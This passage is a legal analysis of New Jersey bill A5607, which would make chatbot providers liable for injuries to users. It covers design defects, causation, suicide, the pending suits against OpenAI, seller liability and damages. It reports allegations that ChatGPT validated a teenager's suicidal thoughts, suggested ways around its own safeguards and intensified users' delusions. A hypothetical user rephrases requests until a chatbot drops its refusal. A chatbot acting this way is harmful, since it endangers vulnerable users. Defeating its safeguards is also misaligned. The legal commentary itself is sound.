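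News coverage of A5607, such as Giella's report, emphasises that providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. On the narrow reading, that would change fairly little once a court had accepted that a chatbot is a product. Care is already no defence to a claim under the NJPLA, but reasonableness is part of the tests for design and warnings. New Jersey Courts also publish an instruction for negligence claims about products, which makes the overlap easy to see:

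| Question | Negligence | Design defect under the NJPLA |
|---|---|---|
| Did the provider know of the danger? | The user must prove that it knew or should have known | Jurors assume that it knew, unless it proves that the danger was unknowable |
| Did it test the chatbot enough? | It had to make reasonable tests | Good tests do not excuse a defective design |
| Was its design reasonable? | Jurors ask what a reasonably careful provider would have done | Jurors ask whether leaving out a safer design made the chatbot not reasonably safe |
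| Did it follow industry practice? | Relevant but not conclusive | Relevant but not conclusive |

Compared with negligence, strict liability helps the user most when the company did not know of a danger it could have discovered. Suppose nobody at the company had realised that its safeguards weakened over long conversations. In a negligence case, the student would have to show that reasonable tests would have revealed the problem. Under the NJPLA, jurors would assume that the company knew and ask whether its design was acceptable given that knowledge. If the company had known, the two claims would be almost the same.

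The template by Winters and colleagues makes a provider liable even if it took all reasonable care "in the design" of the chatbot. But New Jersey judges tell jurors in design cases to decide whether the manufacturer, assuming it knew the danger, was "reasonably careful" in how it designed the product. If A5607 keeps the template's wording, that instruction would be hard to reconcile with the bill, and a user's lawyer could ask the judge to drop the question about care.

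That request might succeed without changing many verdicts. The judge could instead ask jurors whether the chatbot was reasonably safe, which is the act's wording. They would still have to weigh the benefits of a safer design against its costs, because the word "reasonably" in section 2 of the NJPLA describes the product and not the manufacturer's conduct. A provider that had sensibly rejected an expensive and ineffective safeguard would still win.

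### Varying answers and frequent updates

The plaintiff must prove that the defect existed when the product left the manufacturer's control, and the state-of-the-art defence depends on what was feasible at that time. For most goods, that date is easy to establish. A 2020 appeal published by New Jersey Courts concerned a man who died on a tractor with no rollover protection. The manufacturer's predecessor had made the tractor in 1975, so the parties argued about whether a folding protective bar was feasible then.

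A chatbot on a website never leaves the provider's control in this sense, because the provider runs it on its own computers and can change it at any time. A court could judge the chatbot as of the day the provider released the model, the day the user first signed up or the day of the harmful answer. The last seems best. Courts ignore safety features invented after a sale because a manufacturer cannot easily improve a tractor it has already sold, but a provider can improve a chatbot for all its users at once. If a court used the day of the answer, a provider still running a 2024 model in 2026 would have to justify it by what was feasible in 2026.

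A model that people download leaves the developer's control, so the older rule fits it well. If the downloader retrains the model to remove its safeguards, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer could have foreseen the change or that the original defect still contributed to the injury.

Updates also make a defect harder to prove. If the provider replaced the model in the student's fourth week, his expert would have to establish which version gave the harmful answers. Testing that version requires the old model, the provider's hidden instructions to it and whatever the chatbot had stored about the student. Outsiders may be unable to test a model once the provider retires it, so the student's lawyer should ask the provider as early as possible to preserve it.

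Even a single version of a chatbot gives different answers to the same question because it chooses its words partly at random, so one bad answer does not show how dangerous it is. If it gets the methotrexate schedule wrong once in 10,000 times and 200,000 people ask each year, about 20 of them will get a dangerous answer. Jurors would weigh the danger to those 20 people against the low cost of a lookup.

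Experts can measure such rates by repeating questions. McBain and colleagues (2025), writing in *Psychiatric Services*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, putting each question to each chatbot 100 times. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. None of the chatbots directly answered the very high-risk questions, but they did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. A similar test would suit the patient's case but would miss the problem in the student's, which appeared only after weeks of conversation. The student's expert would have to replay the whole log many times and count how often the chatbot went wrong.

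### Claims that the act would absorb

The NJPLA makes it difficult for a user to avoid these tests by suing under a different legal theory, because it covers product claims "irrespective of the theory underlying the claim" (reprinted in Justia's *Findings; definitions*, 2024). A separate section excludes certain claims about exposure to toxic substances.

In *In re Lead Paint Litigation*, 26 towns and counties sued paint manufacturers on several theories, including fraud and unjust enrichment, but only the public nuisance claim reached the New Jersey Supreme Court. The court found that their real complaint was a failure to warn and ordered the case dismissed. According to Sills Cummis (2010), the court described New Jersey's Product Liability Act as "encompassing virtually all possible causes of action" for harm from products.

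A negligence claim over a chatbot's design or warnings would probably fail too, although New Jersey Courts tell judges that some negligence claims "probably survive". Their example is a case against the manufacturer and the installer of a fire-extinguishing system. A chatbot user might have a similar claim over something people at the company did. For instance, if an employee read the student's flagged messages and ignored them, the student could argue that his complaint was about the employee and not the product.

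Claims about false advertising can also survive. In *Sun Chemical Corporation v. Fike Corporation* (2020), decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court, an ink manufacturer had bought an explosion suppression system. On the system's first day in operation, a fire broke out, the alarm was inaudible and an explosion injured seven employees. The manufacturer sued under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, which allows triple damages, alleging that the sellers had lied about what the system could do. The court held that a claim about a defect must be brought under the NJPLA, but a claim about an express misrepresentation need not be. If a provider advertised its chatbot as safe for vulnerable people while knowing that it wasn't, a user who lost money as a result might sue for fraud as well.

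*Sun Chemical* also supports the broad reading of Section 4. The court explained that whether the NJPLA applies depends on whether a claim rests on a manufacturing, warning or design defect, not just on whether a product caused the harm. The narrow reading relies on the act's definition, which on its face covers any claim for harm caused by a product. Under the court's test, a user could argue that a claim for "any injury" under Section 4 rests on no defect, so the NJPLA does not apply to it. The court added that the legislature would have said so if it had wanted the NJPLA to displace the Consumer Fraud Act.

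The provider would reply that the Consumer Fraud Act is about deception and expressly adds to the remedies in other laws, whereas Section 4 concerns injuries from the chatbot itself and places chatbots within "product liability actions". That is probably the better argument, but *Sun Chemical* makes the question closer than *Lead Paint* would suggest.

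## Injury, causation and the user's own conduct

Even on the broad reading of Section 4, a user would have to prove that she suffered an injury and that using the chatbot caused it. Providers would dispute both in most serious cases, and they would often argue that the user was partly to blame.

### What counts as an injury

The NJPLA covers claims for "harm". Justia's *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024) and FindLaw reprint the definition, which has four items:

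- physical damage to property, other than to the product itself
- physical illness, injury or death
- pain and suffering, mental anguish or emotional harm
- loss of consortium (the company of an injured spouse) or services, or other loss that derives from the harms above

Emotional harm is a separate item, so a user who developed a mental illness would apparently not also need a physical injury. This would help people like Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued OpenAI in California in October 2026. They allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic, and both are now recovering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents them.

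The harm must already have happened. In *Sinclair v. Merck* (2008), people who had taken the painkiller Vioxx but had no manifest injury sued to make its manufacturer pay for medical tests. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the definition of harm did not cover their claim. A heavy chatbot user who is well but worried about her mental health would probably lose for the same reason.

The list does not include lost money alone. New Jersey law once allowed such claims, and New Jersey Courts describe a 1965 case that extended strict liability to a defective carpet that had hurt nobody and damaged nothing else. Goldberg Segalla's *The Economic Loss Rule in NJ and the “Integrated Product” Doctrine* explains that the 1987 act adopted the opposite principle, the economic loss rule. A man who loses $50,000 on a chatbot's stock tip therefore has no claim under the act. But if a chatbot makes him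 too depressed to work, his lost wages derive from emotional harm and he can recover them. The question is harder if a chatbot convinces him, in a manic episode, that he has invented a new kind of engine, and he spends his savings on patent lawyers. He could argue that this loss also derives from his illness.

Section 4's phrase "any injury" might reach further. On the narrow reading it probably would not, because a product liability action is by definition a claim for "harm". On the broad reading, a court would have to interpret "injury" without a definition. Lawyers do speak of injury to finances or reputation, and EPIC's testimony on A5607 listed scams and damaged reputations among the harms of chatbots. But a judge might hesitate to rely on one undefined word to make providers pay for every bad stock tip, however careful the providers had been.

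| Loss | "Harm" under the NJPLA | "Any injury" on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning or death | Yes | Yes |
| Depression or psychosis | Yes | Very probably |
| Wages lost through depression | Yes | Very probably |
| Savings lost on bad advice | No | Possibly |
| Damaged reputation, without other harm | No | Possibly |
| Dependence, without distress or illness | Probably not | Unclear |

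Dependence is the least certain to count as an injury. Someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day and is content with her life has no mental anguish to sue over, even if her family is alarmed. If she stops sleeping or drops out of college in distress, she has suffered ordinary emotional harm, and her dependence is better understood as the cause of that injury than as the injury itself. The broad reading, which counts dependence itself as an injury, would mainly affect people who are dependent but not yet suffering, and they are the least likely to sue.

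### Proving causation

A plaintiff must prove both factual and proximate cause. Factual cause usually depends on whether the injury would have happened anyway. Proximate cause limits how far responsibility extends, and it depends largely on whether the injury was a foreseeable result. A woman who burned her arm while baking from a chatbot's recipe can show factual cause but not proximate cause.

The New Jersey Courts' jury instruction for manufacturing defects requires the unsafe aspect of the product to have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. A lonely user who has lost his job and is drinking heavily could therefore still win if the chatbot contributed substantially to his breakdown. Prior illness does not defeat a claim either, because defendants are generally liable even if the injured person was already vulnerable, though they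 owe damages only for making the illness worse.

The chat log is unusually good evidence of what happened, since few people injured by a product such as a charger have a timed record of everything it did. But the log is not evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot, so the parties would also argue about statistical evidence.

If 15 in every 100,000 heavy users of a chatbot develop psychosis each year, compared with 10 in 100,000 similar non-users, the chatbot accounts for 5 of the 15 cases. The chance that it caused any one of those users' illness is (15 − 10) / 15, or about 33 percent, which falls short of "more likely than not". The risk would have to more than double for the statistics alone to be enough. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's Supreme Court treated a doubled risk as one piece of evidence, not as a fixed requirement.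 A plaintiff with a weaker statistical case could use her chat log to show, for instance, that her delusion first appeared in one of the chatbot's messages.

If several parties are responsible, jurors assign each a percentage of the fault. Under New Jersey's Comparative Negligence Act, a defendant with 60 percent or more of the fault may have to pay the whole award, while one with less pays only its own share.

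### Suicide as an intervening act

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. For example, a driver who carelessly injured someone would not usually be liable for the victim's later suicide. But under section 455 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the defendant remains liable if the injury deprived the victim of his reason, so that he did not understand what he was doing or could not resist the impulse. Courts also don't apply the traditional rule to people whose job was to prevent the suicide, such as the staff of a psychiatric ward.

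New Jersey's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988). A woman admitted to a hospital after an overdose injured herself again there. The court did not let the defendants blame her, because their duty included protecting her from injuring herself.

*Komlodi v. Picciano* (2014) is closer to a product case. A doctor prescribed a skin patch containing fentanyl, a strong painkiller, to a woman with a history of drug and alcohol abuse. She put the patch in her mouth and suffered brain damage. The court ordered a new trial because some jury instructions were wrong, but accepted that jurors could consider whether her act had broken the chain of causation. A reasonably foreseeable intervening act does not break the chain.

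A large chatbot provider would struggle to deny that a user's suicide was foreseeable. OpenAI, for example, has estimated how many of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. A provider would do better to argue that, unlike a hospital, it never took charge of the user's safety. Section 4 would weaken that argument, since a duty to "ensure" that a chatbot does not injure its users arguably includes ensuring that it does not lead them to injure themselves. But the bill does not mention suicide, and a court could apply the traditional rule however it reads section 4.

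Much would depend on what the chatbot did. If it encouraged a user to hurt himself, as in the student's case, it was dangerous because it could lead him to do so. If it helped him with homework and missed a passing remark about death, a jury could easily find that his death had other causes.

### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the major suits against OpenAI are in California and apply other states' law, but they show which disputes about causation would probably arise in New Jersey.

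*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, was the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), his parents allege that GPT-4o, the model he was using, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes strict liability and negligence claims, each for both design and warnings. In New Jersey, the NJPLA would probably absorb the negligence claims.

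OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the chatbot. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the company was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

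Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts could support either side's case. They make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but he had told the chatbot about the danger, which makes the harm more foreseeable. The 100 referrals could also support either side, because they are evidence that a safeguard was working and that the system kept detecting a risk while the conversation went on. Jurors would need to read the whole log to decide which matters more. OpenAI (2025) submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and by December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

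A suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, would test causation where the user had no known earlier illness. His father alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted and later romanticised death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) quotes him as saying that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Habibs, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If a jury accepted that, OpenAI could not blame a long illness for his death. But the lack of another known explanation would not prove that the chatbot was responsible.

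The plaintiffs and the dead also include adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, quotes a court filing that describes eight of the suits. Five of those suits involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of the eight involved minors.

Thirty-three suits, including *Raine*, are now before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026). They are at an early stage, and Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). News coverage up to early December mentions no verdict, settlement or trial date, and no finding that ChatGPT caused anyone's injury.

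Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can often win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product injured a particular person, so the courts may decide little about causation even if these suits succeed.

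### Carelessness and misuse

In most New Jersey injury cases, jurors reduce the plaintiff's damages by her share of the fault. If she lost $1 million and was 30 percent to blame, she receives $700,000. If her share is greater than the defendants' combined share, she receives nothing.

In *Suter*, the case about the metal-rolling machine, the state's Supreme Court held that these rules apply to strict product liability, except that a plaintiff's ordinary carelessness does not count. Her conduct reduces her damages only if she knew of the danger and voluntarily and unreasonably exposed herself to it. Failing to notice a defect, or to guard against one she didn't know about, does not reduce them. For a worker using a factory machine at an assigned task, even knowing of the danger does not reduce damages, because the worker has no real choice.

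A user's carelessness can still matter to causation. In *Johansen v. Makita* (1992), a circular saw injury case, the court ruled that jurors could consider the user's carelessness when deciding what caused the accident, but should not consider it when deciding whether the saw was defective. A chatbot provider could therefore argue that the user's own conduct was the only real cause. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Raine*.

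California courts reduce strict liability awards for a plaintiff's ordinary carelessness. A user who was 30 percent at fault for failing to check a chatbot's advice might lose 30 percent of her damages in California but none in New Jersey. Rulings on this point in the California suits would therefore be a poor guide to Section 4.

A manufacturer is responsible only for uses that it could reasonably foresee, and under *Jurado v. Western Gear Works* (1993) the plaintiff has to prove that any misuse was foreseeable. Many misuses are foreseeable. For example, people stand on chairs, and teenagers lie about their age. Forbidding questions about self-harm in a chatbot's terms of use does not make those questions unforeseeable and is, if anything, evidence that the provider expected them.

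All these rules would apply to Section 4 claims on the narrow reading, and they probably would on the broad reading too, because the Comparative Negligence Act covers product liability and similar theories. No published wording of A5607 abolishes these rules. If one did, NetChoice's objection about users who misuse a chatbot would be fair.

### A patient who ignored a warning

Suppose the man with arthritis saw the usual notice that chatbots can make mistakes, but took methotrexate every day without checking the answer.

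Similar disputes have already reached court. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

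If the arthritis patient claimed that the warning was inadequate, he would have to show that a better one would have changed what he did. New Jersey courts presume that people heed adequate warnings, but the provider could try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that he had ignored the warning he got. His design claim is stronger. He was careless, but he did not know that this answer was wrong, so under *Suter* a jury probably could not reduce his damages.

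The result would change if a pharmacist had told him that taking the drug daily could kill him and he had trusted the chatbot anyway. Because he would have known of the specific danger, jurors could assign him a large share of the fault. If his share were more than half, he would recover nothing. The provider might also win outright by persuading jurors that his decision to ignore the pharmacist was the sole cause of his injury.

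### A user who defeats the safeguards

A man asks a chatbot how to make fireworks at home. It refuses and explains that people lose fingers that way. He spends the evening rewording the request until it gives him instructions, then follows them and loses two fingers.

This is an unusually clear case of knowingly encountering a danger. The provider could also cite *Brown v. United States Stove Co.* (1984), in which a gas heater burned a man after someone had altered it to defeat its safety controls. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer was not liable because the alteration and later abuse of the heater, not its original design, had caused the injury. The comparison is imperfect because the man with the fireworks only typed words and altered nothing.

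His case improves if the safeguard was easy to defeat. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), the court allowed a claim over a machine that its owner had altered, because a jury could find that the alteration was foreseeable and that the original lack of a safety device had contributed to the accident. If one sentence about writing a novel gets around a refusal, an expert could compare the refusal to a blade guard that falls off when someone touches it. But the man would still have known the danger, so he would probably lose much or all of his award.

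Adam Raine's parents would object to any comparison with this man, because they allege that the chatbot itself suggested a way around its safeguards. Courts also expect less judgment from a child than from an adult, and the reasoning in *Cowan* suggests that a provider with a duty to protect a suicidal user cannot blame him for being suicidal.

### A stranger who never used the chatbot

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with paranoid delusions that his neighbour is spying on him, and he attacks her. She has never used the chatbot. On the most natural reading, she is not a "user", so the duty and liability clauses of Section 4 would not cover her.

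She could still sue under the NJPLA. The act defines a claimant as "any person who brings a product liability action", and New Jersey Courts trace to the 1960s the principle that manufacturers owe a duty to everyone whom a product might foreseeably injure. The clause that declares chatbots to be products is not limited to users either, so she would not have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product. She would still have to prove a defect, even on the broad reading.

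The provider would argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. A foreseeable crime does not necessarily break it. In *Clohesy v. Food Circus Supermarkets* (1997), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a supermarket could have a duty to protect customers in its car park even though no similar crime had happened there before. But that duty rested on the supermarket's relationship with its customers, and the neighbour has no relationship with the provider. Even if she won, jurors might assign most of the fault to her attacker. A provider assigned less than 60 percent of the fault would pay only its share of the damages, and the attacker may have no money to pay the rest.

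Two suits over the same deaths in Connecticut show how the positions of a user and a third party differ. Fortune (2025) reports that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, 83, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's delusions and directed them at her before he killed her and himself. According to Hagens Berman, the law firm for the estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a judge allowed the estate's separate federal suit to proceed in April, partly because the judge doubted that her case would resolve every issue in his. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

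If Section 4 governed both cases, the son's estate would not have to prove a defect on the broad reading, but the mother's estate would. His estate would therefore have an easier claim than the estate of the mother he killed, at least until jurors considered his fault. On the narrow reading, both estates would have to prove a defect.

A stranger might also sue over what the provider's staff did. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims' families sued OpenAI for negligence and for providing a defective product. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". According to Edelson, which represents the families, OpenAI acknowledges that it did not alert the police. Later suits allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to alert the police,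 which OpenAI disputes (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*, 2026).

In New Jersey, this might be one of the negligence claims that survive the NJPLA, but the families would have to show that the company had a duty to warn. A New Jersey trial court recognised such a duty in *McIntosh v. Milano* (1979), after a patient killed a young woman, but the defendant was a psychiatrist, not a software company. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no such duty and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have known is harder to make about an account that the company had already flagged.

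Third parties can sometimes get a court's help before anyone attacks them. In April, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for several weeks after his former girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order was temporary, and the judge did not rule on liability.

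New Jersey's legislators could cover people other than the user by replacing "user" with "person" in the duty and liability clauses. A New York bill expressly covers bodily harm to "any third party" from a chatbot's misleading or harmful information.

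## Which businesses would be liable and what they would have to change

Section 4 would make "chatbot providers" liable, which Giella notes include developers and businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available. The NJPLA instead applies to manufacturers and product sellers, and it lets some sellers leave a case by naming the manufacturer. Businesses that offer chatbots they did not build would want to know whether they could still leave a case this way.

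### Who counts as a provider

Under the NJPLA, a manufacturer is anyone who designs, makes, packages or labels "any product or component of a product", according to Counsel Stack's *Definitions relative to actions against product sellers* (2026). A product seller is a business that sells, distributes, installs or markets a product, or "otherwise is involved in placing a product in the line of commerce", as quoted in Karg's *Amazon Can Have Products Liability as a "Product Seller"*.

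| Business | Provider under the template? | Role under the NJPLA | Could it leave by naming the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with its own chatbot | Yes | Manufacturer | No |
| Bank whose service bot runs on a licensed model | Yes | Seller, or manufacturer if it presents the bot as its own | Probably not |
| App store | Yes | Probably a seller | Usually |
| Publisher of a model that anyone can download | Probably, if the model can converse | Manufacturer | No |
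| Public university | Unclear | Possibly a seller | It would rarely need to |

A developer that only licenses its model to other companies could argue that it never supplied a chatbot, as could the publisher of a downloadable model. The NJPLA would weaken that argument, because a model inside a bank's chatbot is a component of a product.

The developer would do better to cite *Zaza v. Marquess and Nell* (1996), in which hot water from a tank in a coffee-decaffeinating plant burned a worker. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the company that built the tank to the plant's specifications was not liable for omitting safety devices that others were supposed to install. A developer could likewise argue that the bank should have added the filters. That argument would be fair if the bank had connected the model to the wrong records, but weak if the model encouraged self-harm, because the developer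 trained the model and the bank did not specify how.

Section 4 would probably cover a bank that offers a chatbot, though the bank might deny that it is in the business of supplying them, because the template's definition of a provider has no exception for businesses whose main trade is something else. Lexplug's *Agurto v. Guhr* summarises a New Jersey appeal in which the court held that someone like the defendant, who mainly repaired machinery but also sold some second-hand, could be a product seller. The bank's position is a little better than his, since it charges nothing for the bot and uses it only to support its accounts.

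The closest precedent for app stores is a 2022 ruling by a federal court in New Jersey, which held that Amazon was a product seller in a case about a hoverboard that a Shenzhen company had sold through Amazon's website. Karg notes that the opinion is unpublished and does not bind the state's courts. On the same reasoning, Apple and Google could be sellers of chatbot apps, but not of chatbots that people open in a browser.

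Someone who publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could be a provider even without charging for it. A seller must be a business by definition, but a manufacturer need not be, and neither must a provider under the template's definition. A student who posts a retrained model online could therefore be a provider. Few people would sue a student, but a company that built a popular service on that model would also be a provider, and would have more money to pay damages.

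New Jersey's Tort Claims Act would protect a public university such as Rutgers, because it bars judgments against public bodies for strict liability, product liability or punitive damages. Courts would expect the legislature to state plainly any intent to remove that protection, and no published version of Section 4 does. A student injured by the university's chatbot could still sue the company that supplied it.

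The definition of a provider, read literally, also covers any employer that gives its staff a chatbot, but workers' compensation law generally stops employees from suing their employer over accidental injuries at work.

### How an innocent seller leaves a case

Since 1995, a product seller in New Jersey has been able to file an affidavit that correctly identifies the manufacturer. The seller is then free of all strict liability claims, with exceptions that Justia's *Affidavit by seller indentifying manufacturer; product seller liability* (2024) reprints. The seller stays in the case if:

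- it had significant control over the design, manufacture, packaging or labelling in a way that relates to the defect
- it created the defect
- it knew or should have known of the defect
- the manufacturer has no presence in the United States, or is bankrupt or has no assets to collect.

The exception for sellers that knew or should have known of a defect kept Amazon from getting the hoverboard claim dismissed. An app store that had received many complaints about a chatbot would also have difficulty getting a claim dismissed. The exception for absent manufacturers could apply to a bank that runs its chatbot on a free model from a foreign developer with no American office.

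The exceptions would not apply to many banks, because the act counts a seller that "holds itself out as a manufacturer to the user" as a manufacturer. If a bank calls its bot Penny, gives it the bank's logo and never mentions the developer, customers may reasonably think the bank made it.

Whether Section 4 would override the affidavit depends partly on which reading a court adopts. On the narrow reading, sellers could probably still use the affidavit, because it is available in "any product liability action against a product seller" and Section 4 places chatbots within such actions. The template also has a clause preserving existing defences. The affidavit fits that clause better than the argument that a chatbot had no defect, because it excuses a seller from an otherwise valid claim.

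A user would answer that Section 4 makes distributors liable even if they took all reasonable care, whereas the 1995 law excuses careful distributors. If they could all leave a lawsuit by filing an affidavit, there would be little reason to cover distributors, although those that knew of a defect or dealt with a bankrupt manufacturer would still have to stay in the case.

On the broad reading, a claim that does not require a defect may not be a product liability action. If it is not, the affidavit would not apply, and an app store would have to rely on the words "any injury it caused" and argue that the developer caused the injury.

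Warnick expects pending Illinois bills to make it harder for defendants to leave cases early, including by this route. That prediction covers a bill about online marketplaces as well as the chatbot bill, so it is only a rough guide to New Jersey. Illinois Senate Bill 3590 is more precise about deployers. It would treat a deployer as the developer if it substantially changed the product, or intentionally misused it against an express warranty, and so caused the harm. New Jersey legislators could adopt that rule to spare businesses that offer a chatbot unchanged.

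### One injury at a bank

Suppose a woman who has missed two mortgage payments asks Penny how to catch up. Penny falsely tells her that the bank has foreclosed and that officers will remove her family that night. She has a breakdown, spends a week in hospital and misses months of work. A jury puts her losses at $500,000.

Most mistakes by a bank's chatbot would be less serious. If Penny had only misstated a deadline and cost the customer a $40 late fee, the customer would have no claim under the NJPLA, because lost money alone is not "harm" under that law.

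She would probably sue both the bank and the developer that supplied the model. The bank is the obvious defendant because she knows who it is and it can pay. She may not know who the developer is, but the bank would have a strong reason to tell her.

The experts find that the bank had connected Penny to another customer's foreclosure file and that the model made up the part about the officers. The jury assigns 65 percent of the fault to the bank and 35 percent to the developer. Because the bank's share is at least 60 percent, she can collect the whole $500,000 from it. The bank can then ask the developer to contribute its 35 percent, or $175,000.

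Their contract may change that result. An indemnity clause is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. Contracts for access to AI models commonly protect the customer against copyright claims, but they often cap the developer's total liability, for example at one year's fees. If the bank pays $120,000 a year for the model, the possibilities include:

| Contract | Bank's final loss | Developer's final loss |
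|---|---|---|
| No relevant clause | $325,000 | $175,000 |
| Developer's liability to the bank capped at $120,000 | $380,000 | $120,000 |
| Bank indemnifies developer for everything | $500,000 | $0 |
| Developer indemnifies bank for everything | $0 | $500,000 |

None of these clauses would reduce what the woman can recover, because she did not sign the contract. New Jersey courts won't make one company pay for another's fault unless the contract clearly requires it, so a vague promise by the bank might not cover the developer's $175,000.

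A seller that did nothing wrong has some protection even without an indemnity clause. In *Promaulayko v. Johns Manville* (1989), an asbestos case, New Jersey's Supreme Court let a distributor recover its whole loss from another distributor higher up the supply chain. The bank could not use that rule because it was partly at fault. Karg warns that an indemnity is "only as good as the ability to collect on it", so one from a start-up with six months of cash would be worth little to the bank.

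### Damages and penalties

A user who won under Section 4 would recover compensatory damages for medical bills, lost earnings, pain and emotional suffering. New Jersey has no general cap on these damages. If the user died, the estate could claim for the user's suffering before death. The family could claim for the financial value of what they lost, including companionship and advice, but traditionally not for their grief.

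To win punitive damages under New Jersey's Punitive Damages Act, a plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with malice or with wanton and wilful disregard for people it could foresee harming. Gross negligence is not enough. Punitive damages are capped at five times the compensatory damages or $350,000, whichever is greater. The woman with the $500,000 award could therefore receive at most $2.5 million more, and someone with a $50,000 award could receive at most $350,000 more.

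In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville* (1986), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed punitive damages in a strict liability case. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly and fixed the problems it found might still owe compensation under Section 4, but it would have a strong defense against a claim for punitive damages.

A5607 would add penalties of its own, though most of them seem to belong to other parts of the bill:

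| Remedy | Injury under Section 4 | Breach of the privacy and disclosure rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | Yes | Yes |
| Punitive damages | Yes, under existing law | In the template, for reckless and knowing violations |
| $5,000 civil penalty per violation | Apparently | Yes |
| Minimum of $5,000 for the user | Probably not | Yes, for "certain provisions" |
| User's legal fees | Probably not | Yes, for "certain provisions" |

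According to the official statement that Pizarro reprinted, the civil penalty applies to violations of "the bill's provisions", which include Section 4. Users can sue only over "certain provisions", which probably do not include Section 4. A user who won would receive the greater of actual damages or $5,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The template by Winters and colleagues caps the award at $5,000 in total for all breaches of the transparency section, but the statement on A5607 mentions no such cap.

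The $5,000 minimum would hardly matter to a user with a serious injury, but it could add up to an enormous sum if a privacy violation affected every user. If a provider kept 200,000 users' chat logs for too long and each user counted as one violation, the private claims would come to $1 billion. A large provider might therefore face greater financial risk from the bill's privacy rules than from Section 4.

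Legal fees matter more to people with moderate injuries. In most American cases each side pays its own lawyer, and injured people usually pay theirs a share of the award. A lawyer is unlikely to spend $100,000 on expert witnesses to win $60,000. Warnick observes that the Illinois chatbot bill's right to recover legal fees would make far more disputes worth pursuing. Unless A5607 gives the same right for Section 4, many claims for smaller injuries would never reach court.

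### Disclaimers, terms of service and arbitration

Companies often try to limit their liability through the terms users accept at sign-up. A disclaimer of all responsibility for injuries would probably fail against a product liability claim. In *Henningsen*, the 1960 case about faulty steering, New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce such a disclaimer in the car's sale contract.

The same court has been more tolerant of waivers by service businesses. In *Stelluti v. Casapenn Enterprises* (2010), a woman was hurt when the handlebars came off a gym's exercise bike during a class. She had signed a waiver, and the court held that it barred her claim for ordinary negligence. A chatbot provider could rely on *Stelluti* if it persuaded a court that it was providing a service, but the product declaration in Section 4 would make its waiver much less useful.

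Courts are more likely to enforce an arbitration clause. It sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court and usually prevents users from suing as a group. Federal law generally stops states from refusing to enforce such clauses just because they require arbitration. In *Atalese v. U.S. Legal Services Group* (2014), New Jersey's Supreme Court required a consumer contract to explain clearly that the customer is giving up the right to go to court. Many companies have rewritten their clauses since then. In 2024, a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple's claims over an Uber crash to arbitration because of terms accepted in Uber's food-delivery app on the wife's phone.

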